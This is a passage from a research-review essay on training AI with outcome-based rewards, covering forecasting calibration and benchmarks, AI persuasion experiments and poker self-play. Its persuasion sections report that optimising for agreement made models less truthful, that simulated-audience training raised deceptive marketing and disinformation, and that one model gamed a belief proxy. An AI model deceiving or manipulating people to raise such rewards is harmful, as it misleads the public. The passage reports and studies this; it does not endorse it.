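Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is certain and wrong scores 1. If the event's true chance is q, the expected score is

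q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the term (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. Honest probabilities therefore get the best score on average, a property that statisticians call strict propriety. A reward for naming the likelier outcome lacks this property because it treats 51% and 99% alike. The other term, q(1 − q), comes from chance in the outcome, so even a perfect forecaster has an average score of 0.21 on events with a 70% probability.

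In training, a model makes several forecasts of the same event. Suppose a settlement has a true chance of 70% and the model's four forecasts are 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Each forecast's reward is its negative Brier score, and its advantage is that reward minus the average reward of the four.

| Forecast | Advantage if they settle | Advantage if they don't | Average advantage | Average under GRPO's formula |
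|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 | −0.64 |
| 60% | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 | −0.07 |
| 70% | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.015 | +0.29 |
| 80% | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 | +0.42 |

Any single result pushes the model towards one of the extremes, but over many such questions the honest forecast has the highest average advantage. The last column uses the full GRPO formula, which also divides by the group's standard deviation. With that formula, a forecast of 80% has a higher average advantage than the honest one. Rewards are more spread out when there is no settlement, so the division magnifies the penalty for overconfidence less than the gain.

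Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that this division can distort a model's probabilities. In their experiments, it made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct. They leave the division out, as do several other teams that train forecasters.

### How luck hides skill

Suppose again that the true chance is 0.7, and compare a forecaster who says 0.7 with one who says 0.6. If the event happens, the better forecaster's Brier score is lower by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). If it doesn't, the better forecaster's score is higher by 0.13 (0.49 against 0.36). The better forecaster's average advantage is

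0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

with a standard deviation of about 0.092 per question. After n independent questions the standard error is 0.092 ÷ √n, so the advantage reaches two standard errors at about 340 questions. Even then, a test at that threshold would miss it about half the time.

The earlier comparison between forecasts of 70% and 50% needed only 84 questions. That number quadruples each time the gap halves, so telling 70% from 65% would take about 1,340. Real questions are also rarely independent, since ten questions about one war may all depend on the same ceasefire. A training run can average out this noise over thousands of questions, but a tournament with 50 or 100 has too few to do so.

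### Training on the past

A language model's training text stops at some date, so developers can test its forecasts on later events whose outcomes people already know. They can choose a question from after that date, show the model only articles published before the forecast was due, and score its answer immediately. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to determine the outcome, and that model can read later news but never sees the forecasts. Because the events are already over, the forecaster can't make its predictions come true the way the New York physician did with typhoid.

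The main danger is a leak of later information. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had a model write questions from news articles and found that more than 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer. Search engines can also leak results, because publishers update old articles and later events affect which pages rank highly. A model may remember the outcome from its training text. Telling it to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't work well, according to research cited by Metaculus, a forecasting platform.

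Small leaks matter because real differences in skill are small. If a model has a Brier score of 0.20 and leaks give it the answers to 5% of the questions, its score improves to 0.19, the same size of improvement that takes 340 questions to detect. Leaks also harm training. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

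A fixed archive of old news is the safest defence against leaks. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, combined one with a live web search. A reviewing model, which was given neither the question nor the answer, withheld the 16% of about 300,000 pages that it couldn't confidently date to before the forecast. The archive alone gave about four-fifths of the benefit of both sources, so leaks from the web probably explain little of the improvement.

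Developers can't easily use past events to train a model in long-range forecasting. If a model's training text runs up to 2025, it already includes the outcomes of most earlier events, so developers can use only later events for forecasting practice. Those events provide thousands of questions that took days or weeks to resolve, but none that took ten years. To train on ten-year questions, developers would need a capable model whose training text stopped more than ten years ago.

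### What outcome training has achieved

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 questions generated from news. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the actual outcome. This score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does. On 293 questions from Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. A model seven times larger, without this training, scored 0.211.

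The untrained model had barely beaten a constant forecast of 50%, so it had plenty of room to improve. The test questions began in February 2025, before Qwen3's release that April. Chandak and colleagues note that Qwen3's developer has never published the date its training text ends. Some outcomes could have been in that text, though the poor initial score suggests the model didn't know many of them.

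Chandak and colleagues began their test in May 2025 to avoid this problem. They turned about 248,000 articles into 52,000 training questions, most of which asked for a name or place rather than a yes or no. Yes-or-no questions often reward bad reasoning, because a model can guess right half the time.

On open-ended questions, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time when the reward was a version of the Brier score. A guess with a 10% chance of being right received an average reward of only 0.01, compared with zero for answering "Unknown". Adding a point for each correct answer raised that average to 0.11, and the model then answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. On 302 new questions, the trained 8-billion-parameter model got a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, but some larger models gave the right answer more often.

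Ye and colleagues also trained their model to search for evidence. They had it forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates, so one outcome could be used to reward several forecasts. Their version of the Brier score adds up the errors for every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2. On 230 later events, the model's score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training with only one date per event gave a score of 0.668.

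When the trained and untrained versions of the model were given the same articles, the trained version's score was better by about 0.06. Replacing the articles the untrained version had found with those the trained version had found improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. The training had therefore mainly taught the model to turn evidence into probabilities.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model trained on 2,113 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, beat every frontier model tested. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). Both did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25, and a gap of 0.002 on so few questions could easily be luck. The questions were hard because the researchers had excluded those on which the market was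 nearly certain, but the market price, which the models couldn't see, still scored 0.189.

Outcome training clearly improves these models, but no experiment here showed one outperforming human forecasters. The market was well ahead of the models trained by Afifi and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues, and Turtel and colleagues did not compare theirs with people. The teams also have different commercial interests. Turtel's team works at Lightning Rod Labs, which builds forecasting models and training data, and Afifi's works at Future Principle, which develops forecasting agents. Chandak's team is academic, and Ye's comes from Georgia Tech and Amazon.

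### AI forecasters against the best people

The strongest AI forecasters usually combine several frontier models with software that manages their research. For example, a system by Cassi AI breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Outsiders don't know how much the underlying models were trained on forecasting, so the success of these systems can show that AI forecasts well, but not that training on outcomes is the reason.

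In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, uses "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall, and Cassi's ranked above them on market questions.

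For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would appear 41% of the time. This is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it, because a test with too little data can also miss a real difference. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though they usually discuss and revise them often. They also answered different questions from the newer AI systems, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute plans to collect a new round of human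 forecasts in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, which ForecastBench supplies with its market questions. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, found that 442 of 527 entrants did significantly worse than the market. None reliably did better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest to doing so.

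Entrants had to beat the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price they were given and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). Dominus describes them as failing to beat the price they were given, but an entrant could have beaten that price and still failed the test. In the same analysis, ForecastBench's own baseline models did barely better than a constant 50% when they weren't given a price. They did much better when given one, but would have done better still by copying it.

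Metaculus provides a fairer comparison, because its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems at about the same time, and the AI systems can't see their answers. It pools each side's forecasts and scores the AI team against the professionals, with zero meaning equal accuracy. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team scored −20.0. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25 on 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals were still slightly ahead, though the difference could be due to chance. Nine of the ten professionals also beat every individual AI system.

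Before the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup ended, Metaculus forecasters gave an AI system a 15% chance of winning it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI won on 5 September and that others came second and fifth. The cup has only about 50 questions and is open to hundreds of entrants, so the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as skilled. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

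Newer general models may be catching up with specialised systems. Wang and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on questions posed as of 1 July 2026. On the 54 that matched a Polymarket question, the leading models did about as well as the market without seeing its price, and three scored slightly higher than the market. This is better evidence of independent forecasting than a score from a model that was shown the price. But the sample is small, and some of the benchmark's questions were written when the outcomes were already visible.

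### Parity, a clear lead and the limit of prediction

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly those who work in teams and use simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Their reason, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, is that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, which limits how accurate they can be, and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". If they are right, AI would level off near human level at this task however well developers trained it.

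The prediction has held so far, since it is compatible with parity and no result yet shows AI clearly ahead of a strong human team. The earlier reply that their predictions are already false, or soon will be, is therefore premature about forecasting. The available tests also mix geopolitics with business, sport and finance. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten judged the best AI systems very slightly better than top people in finance and very slightly worse in everything else.

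A lead could be hard to detect. By the arithmetic of the earlier example, 99 questions can reveal a difference at two standard errors only if the worse forecaster is off by about 18 percentage points. Metaculus uses a different score, so this is only a rough guide. If an AI team were better by five points, reaching the same threshold would take more than 13 tournaments of that size, and the systems would change long before then. Astral Codex Ten predicts a decisive answer within two years, but that would require either a large lead or many more questions.

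A lead too small to detect could still be valuable. Suppose a market prices an event at 60% when its true chance is 70%. A bettor who knows this can pay 60 cents for a contract worth 70 cents on average and expect a return of about 17% before fees. A developer of Preseen's system reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This is weak evidence of superior accuracy, because people hear more about winners than losers, and a program can also profit by searching hundreds of markets faster than people can. It does suggest that whether a system "meaningfully outperforms" could depend on whether it is judged by a statistical test or by business results.

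Parity can't show whether people are near the limit of prediction, because two equally accurate forecasters might both be at the limit or both be far below it. The limit also depends on what a forecaster knows. Suppose that 70% of pay disputes end in a settlement. A forecaster who says 70% every time has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and all of that error looks like unavoidable luck. But if the employers' accounts would divide the disputes into two equal groups, with settlement rates of 90% and 50%, a forecaster who read the accounts and predicted those rates would have an expected score of 0.17.

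AI systems have an advantage in gathering such information. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. It also describes avoidable weaknesses, such as web pages that AI systems can't open and mistakes in applying probability. If AI systems already match top forecasters despite these faults, fixing the faults should make them more accurate, so the best human forecasters are probably not at the limit of forecasting accuracy.

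Averaging forecasts helps only when the individual forecasts contain errors, so gains from combining them are another sign that forecasters could improve. Metaculus found that the best single AI system in the spring tournament scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten systems scored about −2. The differences were noisy, but they suggest that even the best system had room to improve. If teams of people and AI systems reliably beat either group alone, that would be strong evidence that neither group had reached the limit of forecasting accuracy.

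Wang and colleagues found that models did worse than a constant forecast of 50% on about a quarter of their questions. These failures don't necessarily show room for improvement, because even a perfect forecaster would do badly on many questions. When an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen, an honest forecast of 70% gets a Brier score of 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Cases in which a model misused good evidence are more telling, for example when it applied a fact about one coin's production schedule to a different coin.

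The premise about substitutes is weaker in short-range forecasting because a reward from real outcomes doesn't depend on anyone's ability to recognise a good forecast, and so doesn't limit AI to human level. If AI forecasters do level off at human level, the cause will more likely be scarce information, noisy training or limits on how well events can be predicted. Long-range forecasts remain much harder to train. Chandak and colleagues' training made forecasts of events up to 2028 more consistent with one another, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

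To help with strategy, forecasts must also cover the consequences of a choice. The union wants to know how a strike would change the chance that the employer settles, not just whether the employer will settle. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concludes that AI now equals or beats top people on ordinary forecasting questions. But it reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

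Outcomes also provide less feedback on conditional questions, such as whether a strike would work if a union called one. If the union doesn't strike, nobody finds out, and the model gets no reward for its forecast. Training only on strikes that took place could mislead the model, because unions tend to strike when they expect to win. It might learn that strikes usually succeed, when those strikes succeeded because the unions had chosen employers who could afford to pay.

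## Persuasion and learning from measured changes of mind

A union that wants public support for a strike can test its arguments more easily than the strike itself. It can send one message to a random half of a group and another to the rest, then ask everyone how strongly they support the strike. Because the messages were assigned at random, any difference in support too large to be luck comes from the messages.

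Persuasion therefore has a usable reward even though no argument is the correct answer:

persuasive effect = average agreement after a persuasive conversation − average agreement after a neutral one

Researchers also ask for people's opinions beforehand to account for where each person started. This works because opinions are fairly steady. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, the control group's opinions hardly changed between the two measurements (a correlation of 0.94).

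### Choosing the replies that change minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 19 AI models changed people's political views, using 76,977 participants in the UK. Each person rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements on a political issue, discussed the issue with a model for up to ten turns, and then rated the statements again.

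The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicted from a partial conversation how persuasive the whole conversation would be. At every turn, the persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one to send. The researchers tested this method on new participants, so they didn't rely on the reward model's own predictions to measure its success.

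For open models, this added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect. A small 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with or slightly ahead of a version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, and in one of the two experiments they gained nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also think their method understates what such a reward could do, because all the candidate replies at a given turn followed the same instructions.

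They also trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Luck could explain why copying the successful conversations achieved so little. Suppose that conversations differ in real persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that differences between people add random variation with a standard deviation of 20 points. The most successful sixth of conversations would then look about 30 points better than average, but only about 0.3 of those points would come from better arguments. The rest would come from people who were ready to change their minds anyway. A reward model can make better use of the same noisy results because it also learns from the failures and averages over all the results.

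The contrast fits the first two premises of the argument for a ceiling. Imitation did not improve the models, but training with a reward that could still rank their replies did. However, the conversations the models imitated came from other AI models, so the experiment doesn't test whether human examples limit performance.

The reward also lowered the share of accurate claims in the open models' arguments by 2.2 percentage points, whereas imitation raised it by 4.9. Instructions affected accuracy more than either. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

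The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the number of claims, by about 0.3 points per claim, and models that made more claims also made more mistakes. Agreement is therefore a suitable reward for a campaign that doesn't care about truth, but it is only a proxy for anyone who wants a better-informed public, and increasing it made the models less truthful.

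### AI against expert persuaders

The 2025 experiments had no human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) added them in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The experts included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten policy positions that everyone argued for, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people being persuaded were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

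| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them. They saw how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion and what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. In an analysis that compared debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. The best individual human persuader had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI.

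The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. With the limits, the AI's lead was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner was making false claims.

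With equal time and space, the AI argued about as well as very good debaters, which is roughly what we would expect if training on human data limited it to human level. Its lead came from delivering more material. That is still a real advantage, since six times as many words can shift a voter's opinion just as a better argument can. But the rules stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer, and a campaign office with researchers and ready-made replies could work much faster than a lone debater. The AI beat the best individuals in the experiment, but nobody has yet tested it against such a team.

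Hackenburg and colleagues gave ordinary commercial models written instructions and did not train them on changes of opinion. Their result is strong evidence that AI can surpass the best human persuaders, at least in text, but it isn't evidence that AI did so through rewards based on human reactions.

Such reactions did play a small part, because the researchers told the models to rely on information, an instruction they chose based on the 2025 experiments. Those experiments were a search over only eight instructions, with thousands of real people as the evaluator. This instruction came out best, 2.3 points ahead of simply telling a model to be as persuasive as possible. The AI would probably have beaten the debaters without this instruction, but subtracting 2.3 from its 4.6-point lead gives only a rough estimate of the margin, because the two studies used different models.

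The companies' own training may have contributed more. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size and found that the newer one was less accurate but 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger gain than they would expect from training a model with 100 times as much computing power. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed. If training on users' approval increases persuasiveness as a side effect, human reactions have already made models more persuasive than these experiments can show.

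### Donations, and opinions months later

Agreeing with a statement costs nothing, so the 2026 study also measured donations. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude increased them by 21.3 pence. However, the canvassers had to work by text and may do better face to face.

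In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people responded, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the humans'. After about four and a half months, Hackenburg and colleagues found no effect on a new decision about donating, whether the persuader had been an AI or a human.

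So a reward measured minutes after a conversation mostly reflects an effect that will fade. A developer who wants lasting changes of mind has to either wait months for the reward, as in forecasting, or assume that the most persuasive approach at first will also have the most lasting effect. The follow-up gives that assumption some support, since the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did.

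### What the reward costs

Even the quick measurement is noisy. Suppose that changes in agreement vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 20 points. To tell two versions of a model apart at two standard errors, a developer needs

conversations per version = 2 × (2 × standard deviation ÷ difference)²

For a difference of one point, that is 2 × 40², or 3,200, conversations with each version. Participants in the 2026 study earned about £12 an hour for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, so the 6,400 conversations for two versions would cost around £18,000. A standard deviation of 10 would cut the number to 800 per version.

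Detecting the difference months later would take far more conversations. If the difference shrank in the same proportion as the AI's effect did, from 12.9 to 1.9, the developer would need almost 150,000 conversations with each version.

As in forecasting, training can average out this noise, although a single pair of conversations would favour the better version only about 51% of the time. Another problem is that a person who has heard one argument for a strike can't then hear 15 others fresh, and more money won't change that. Each attempt needs a new person, and most of the noise comes from differences between people.

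A reward model trained on real conversations avoids much of this difficulty. Collecting those conversations might be cheap for an AI company, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the 2026 study, doesn't allow researchers to share the full transcripts, partly because transcripts marked with their effects on opinion could help someone train a persuasive model.

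### Training against simulated people

A language model that plays the person is a cheaper substitute for a real one. A developer can reset it, run it thousands of times at once, and look inside it to see whether an argument is working.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, did all of this. They gave each simulated persuadee a hidden psychological profile, such as a dislike of being pushed, and a decision to make about health, money, work, education or a relationship. After every turn they put three yes-or-no questions to a copy of the persuadee, including whether it was now more open to the proposal. For each question,

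belief = probability of answering yes − probability of answering no

The reward for a turn was half the change in belief, averaged over the three questions. If the probability of "yes" rises from 30% to 60% on all three questions and the probability of "no" falls from 70% to 40%, belief goes from −0.4 to +0.2 and the reward is 0.3. The persuader got another reward at the end, which depended mostly on whether the persuadee accepted.

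A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, trained this way, won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios. Trained without the turn-by-turn reward, it won 35.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the untrained models, won 25.8%. But when the researchers doubled the weight on the turn-by-turn reward, acceptance fell to 30.0%, though the persuadees' measured belief ended just as high. The model had learned to make them receptive without getting a decision, so measured belief was no longer a reliable proxy for acceptance, even inside the simulation.

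The trained model did well against persuadees played by models it hadn't encountered in training, with acceptance rates of 75% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This means it had learned more than the quirks of one simulator. Liu and colleagues leave open whether it had learned to persuade people.

Simulated listeners may not change their minds as real people would. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small Llama model to persuade a listener played by a larger one. On a seven-point scale of support, training increased the listener's average shift over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38. With a Mistral model as the listener, the shift increased from 1.34 to 1.67. The gain carried over to the new listener, but the choice of listener affected the shift much more than training did. Two simulators that differ this much can't both be good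 models of the same public. Cheng and You asked 45 people to check the simulated listener's reactions, which they mostly found reasonable, but a reaction can look reasonable without being the one a real listener would have.

Simulated people also tend to be too agreeable. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) trained a model to raise money for charity, with rewards for agreement and donations and a penalty if the donor later backed out. In their sample conversation, the simulated donor is enthusiastic from its first reply. When the fundraiser asks how much it would like to give, the donor switches to the fundraiser's role and asks whether $2 would feel comfortable. A model that practised on donors like this one would learn little about dealing with reluctant people.

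One remedy is to build known human biases into the simulator. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, used formulas from psychology and economics, including one that describes people who underreact to evidence:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

With α and β both equal to 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. Suppose a juror thinks the odds of guilt are 1 to 3 and then hears testimony that is nine times as likely if the defendant is guilty. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by nine, which makes them 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If β is 0.5, the testimony multiplies the odds by only three, and the juror ends at 50%. Small models that practised on a mixture of such jurors changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models that practised only on perfectly rational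 ones, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. This gain is modest, and it was measured with a machine as the listener rather than a person.

A simulated audience can also reward dishonesty. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users, and instructed them to stay truthful. A 6.3% rise in sales still came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

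These increases look much larger than the loss of accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues found with real people, though the two studies measured different things. Simulated audiences may be easier to fool, or stronger training may find more ways to mislead. The people in the 2026 study were so bad at spotting false claims that they would have done little to discourage a model from misleading them. A developer could check these explanations by training a persuader mainly on simulated people and testing it regularly on real ones. The 2025 reward model, which learned from more than 50,000 real conversations, is the best evidence so far that a learned stand-in for human reactions can help make a model more persuasive to real people.

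### Elections and influence campaigns

If AI is this persuasive, its effects should be visible outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli looked for them after the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found very little. He reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of the spending. He argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

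Polling errors are weak evidence here because they have many causes, such as which voters answer surveys and who turns out, and any of these could hide a small effect. Final polls would also already include anyone the advertisements had won over earlier. AI-generated advertisements also differ from conversations, which the 2025 experiments found were 41% to 52% more persuasive than written messages from the same models. The lead of conversations over AI-generated video could be larger or smaller.

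Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more useful. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters, and 1.7% of the people it contacted replied. Suppose everyone who replied had shifted by the full 12.9 points found in the follow-up sample. Average agreement among everyone contacted would have risen by about 0.2 points, and by about 0.03 points once the effect had faded. No poll could detect either change. A chatbot could therefore be as persuasive as the experiments suggest and still have no detectable effect on an election if hardly anyone talks to it.

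Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, reaches a similar view in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). He considers persuading people the "easy" part and getting their attention the hard one. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 for each voter won over, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is small, even though AI makes arguments nearly free, because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people. The 2026 study reports the same limitation in its own results, since few people outside a paid survey will spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a stranger.

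Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of impact, and many replied to their own posts because nobody else did. The report is from 2024, when models were much weaker, and it covers only operations that OpenAI caught. A successful one would be harder to notice. Still, governments and campaigns have had strong reasons to use AI persuasion for several years, and Tadepalli could find no clear case in which it made a difference.

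### Persuasion as a test for other fields

Tadepalli thinks this matters beyond politics because researchers can compare how well a model persuades people in tests with how well it persuades them in the world. In most fuzzy fields, real-world performance is too hard to measure for such a comparison. He argues that if models excel in experiments but fail in elections, their progress on research benchmarks might not carry over to real research either.

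Persuasion experiments are somewhat like research benchmarks, because both leave out part of the real work. An experiment provides a willing listener and a fixed topic, and measures only whether the listener then changes their mind. A campaigner also has to choose the issue, get people to listen and earn their trust. A research benchmark similarly provides the question, and choosing the question may be the hardest part of research.

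But the field evidence doesn't show that AI is worse than people at those other parts. A reply rate of 1.7% is hard to interpret without the rate for texts that human volunteers write to the same voters, which Tadepalli doesn't give. Human campaigners struggle to get attention too, and some of the obstacles, such as spam filters and people's dislike of political messages, would stop even a brilliant persuader. Replies are also quicker and easier to measure than changes of mind, so if AI is bad at getting attention, a developer could train it on reply rates. Research judgment has no such measure, so getting attention is a poor stand-in for it.

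### Opinions and interests

Nearly all of these results concern opinions that people could change without giving anything up. Narayanan and Kapoor were considering a different task, getting someone to act against their own interests, when they predicted that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at persuasion. The donation experiment comes closest to that task, but the money was an unexpected £1 bonus, and many people are glad to have given to a children's charity. Talking a person out of their savings, or an official into breaking a rule, would meet more resistance than changing someone's answer to a survey question about housing policy.

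Researchers can't ethically run that experiment with real stakes, so they can't collect a reward signal for this part of persuasion as easily as for the rest. Fraudsters could collect one, because they quickly learn whether a victim has paid.

A model could help the union win over newspaper readers, and the union could measure how well each message worked. Persuading the employer is different because the employer loses something by agreeing, as did the rival players whom Meta's program Cicero negotiated with in the board game Diplomacy. The employer may accept every fact in the union's case and still refuse to pay, because it thinks the members can't afford a third week on strike.

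## What superhuman poker and Diplomacy play shows about strategy

In a pay dispute, the employer knows how much it could afford, the union knows how long its members can go without wages, and each has reason to mislead the other. Poker players also bluff about their cards, and AI programs have been beating top professionals at poker since 2017. Those programs learned by playing against themselves, without records of human games. If the same method worked for pay talks, premise 4 would be false for strategy.

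### A strategy that can't lose on average

A small card game shows why self-play can work without human examples. Ann and Ben each put one chip in the pot. Ann draws a card, which is equally likely to be high or low, and hides it from Ben. With a high card, she always bets another chip. With a low card, she can either bluff by betting a chip or give up the pot. If she bets, Ben can fold and lose the pot, or call by adding a chip. If he calls, Ann wins the pot with a high card and loses it with a low one.

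If Ann never bluffs, Ben can fold whenever she bets, so she wins one chip with each high card, loses one with each low card, and breaks even. If she always bluffs, Ben can call every time, and she breaks even again. But if she bluffs with a third of her low cards, she wins a third of a chip per hand on average, whether Ben calls or folds. Ben can keep her from winning more by calling two bets out of three. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

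The game is also zero-sum: whatever one player wins, the other loses. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, provided the players take turns in the better seat. In rock-paper-scissors this guarantees only a tie, but in a game as complicated as poker, opponents make mistakes, and the equilibrium player profits from them without studying the opponent.

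Regret minimisation is a way for a program to find such a strategy by playing against itself. After each hand, the program updates a running total for every action it could have taken:

new regret = old regret + what the action would have earned − what the current strategy earned on average

It then chooses each action with probability proportional to that action's regret, ignoring actions with negative regret. Suppose Ann starts with zero regret for every action and draws four low cards in a row. A bluff wins 1 chip if Ben folds and loses 2 if he calls, while giving up always loses 1.

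| Hand | Ann's chance of bluffing | Ben's response to a bet | Regret for bluffing afterwards | Regret for giving up afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Fold | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 100% | Call | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 100% | Call | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 50% | Call | 0.5 | 1.5 |

On the next low card, Ann bluffs with a probability of 0.5 ÷ 2, or 25%. Ben adjusts his calls by the same rule. Their strategies keep swinging, but their average over all hands approaches the equilibrium.

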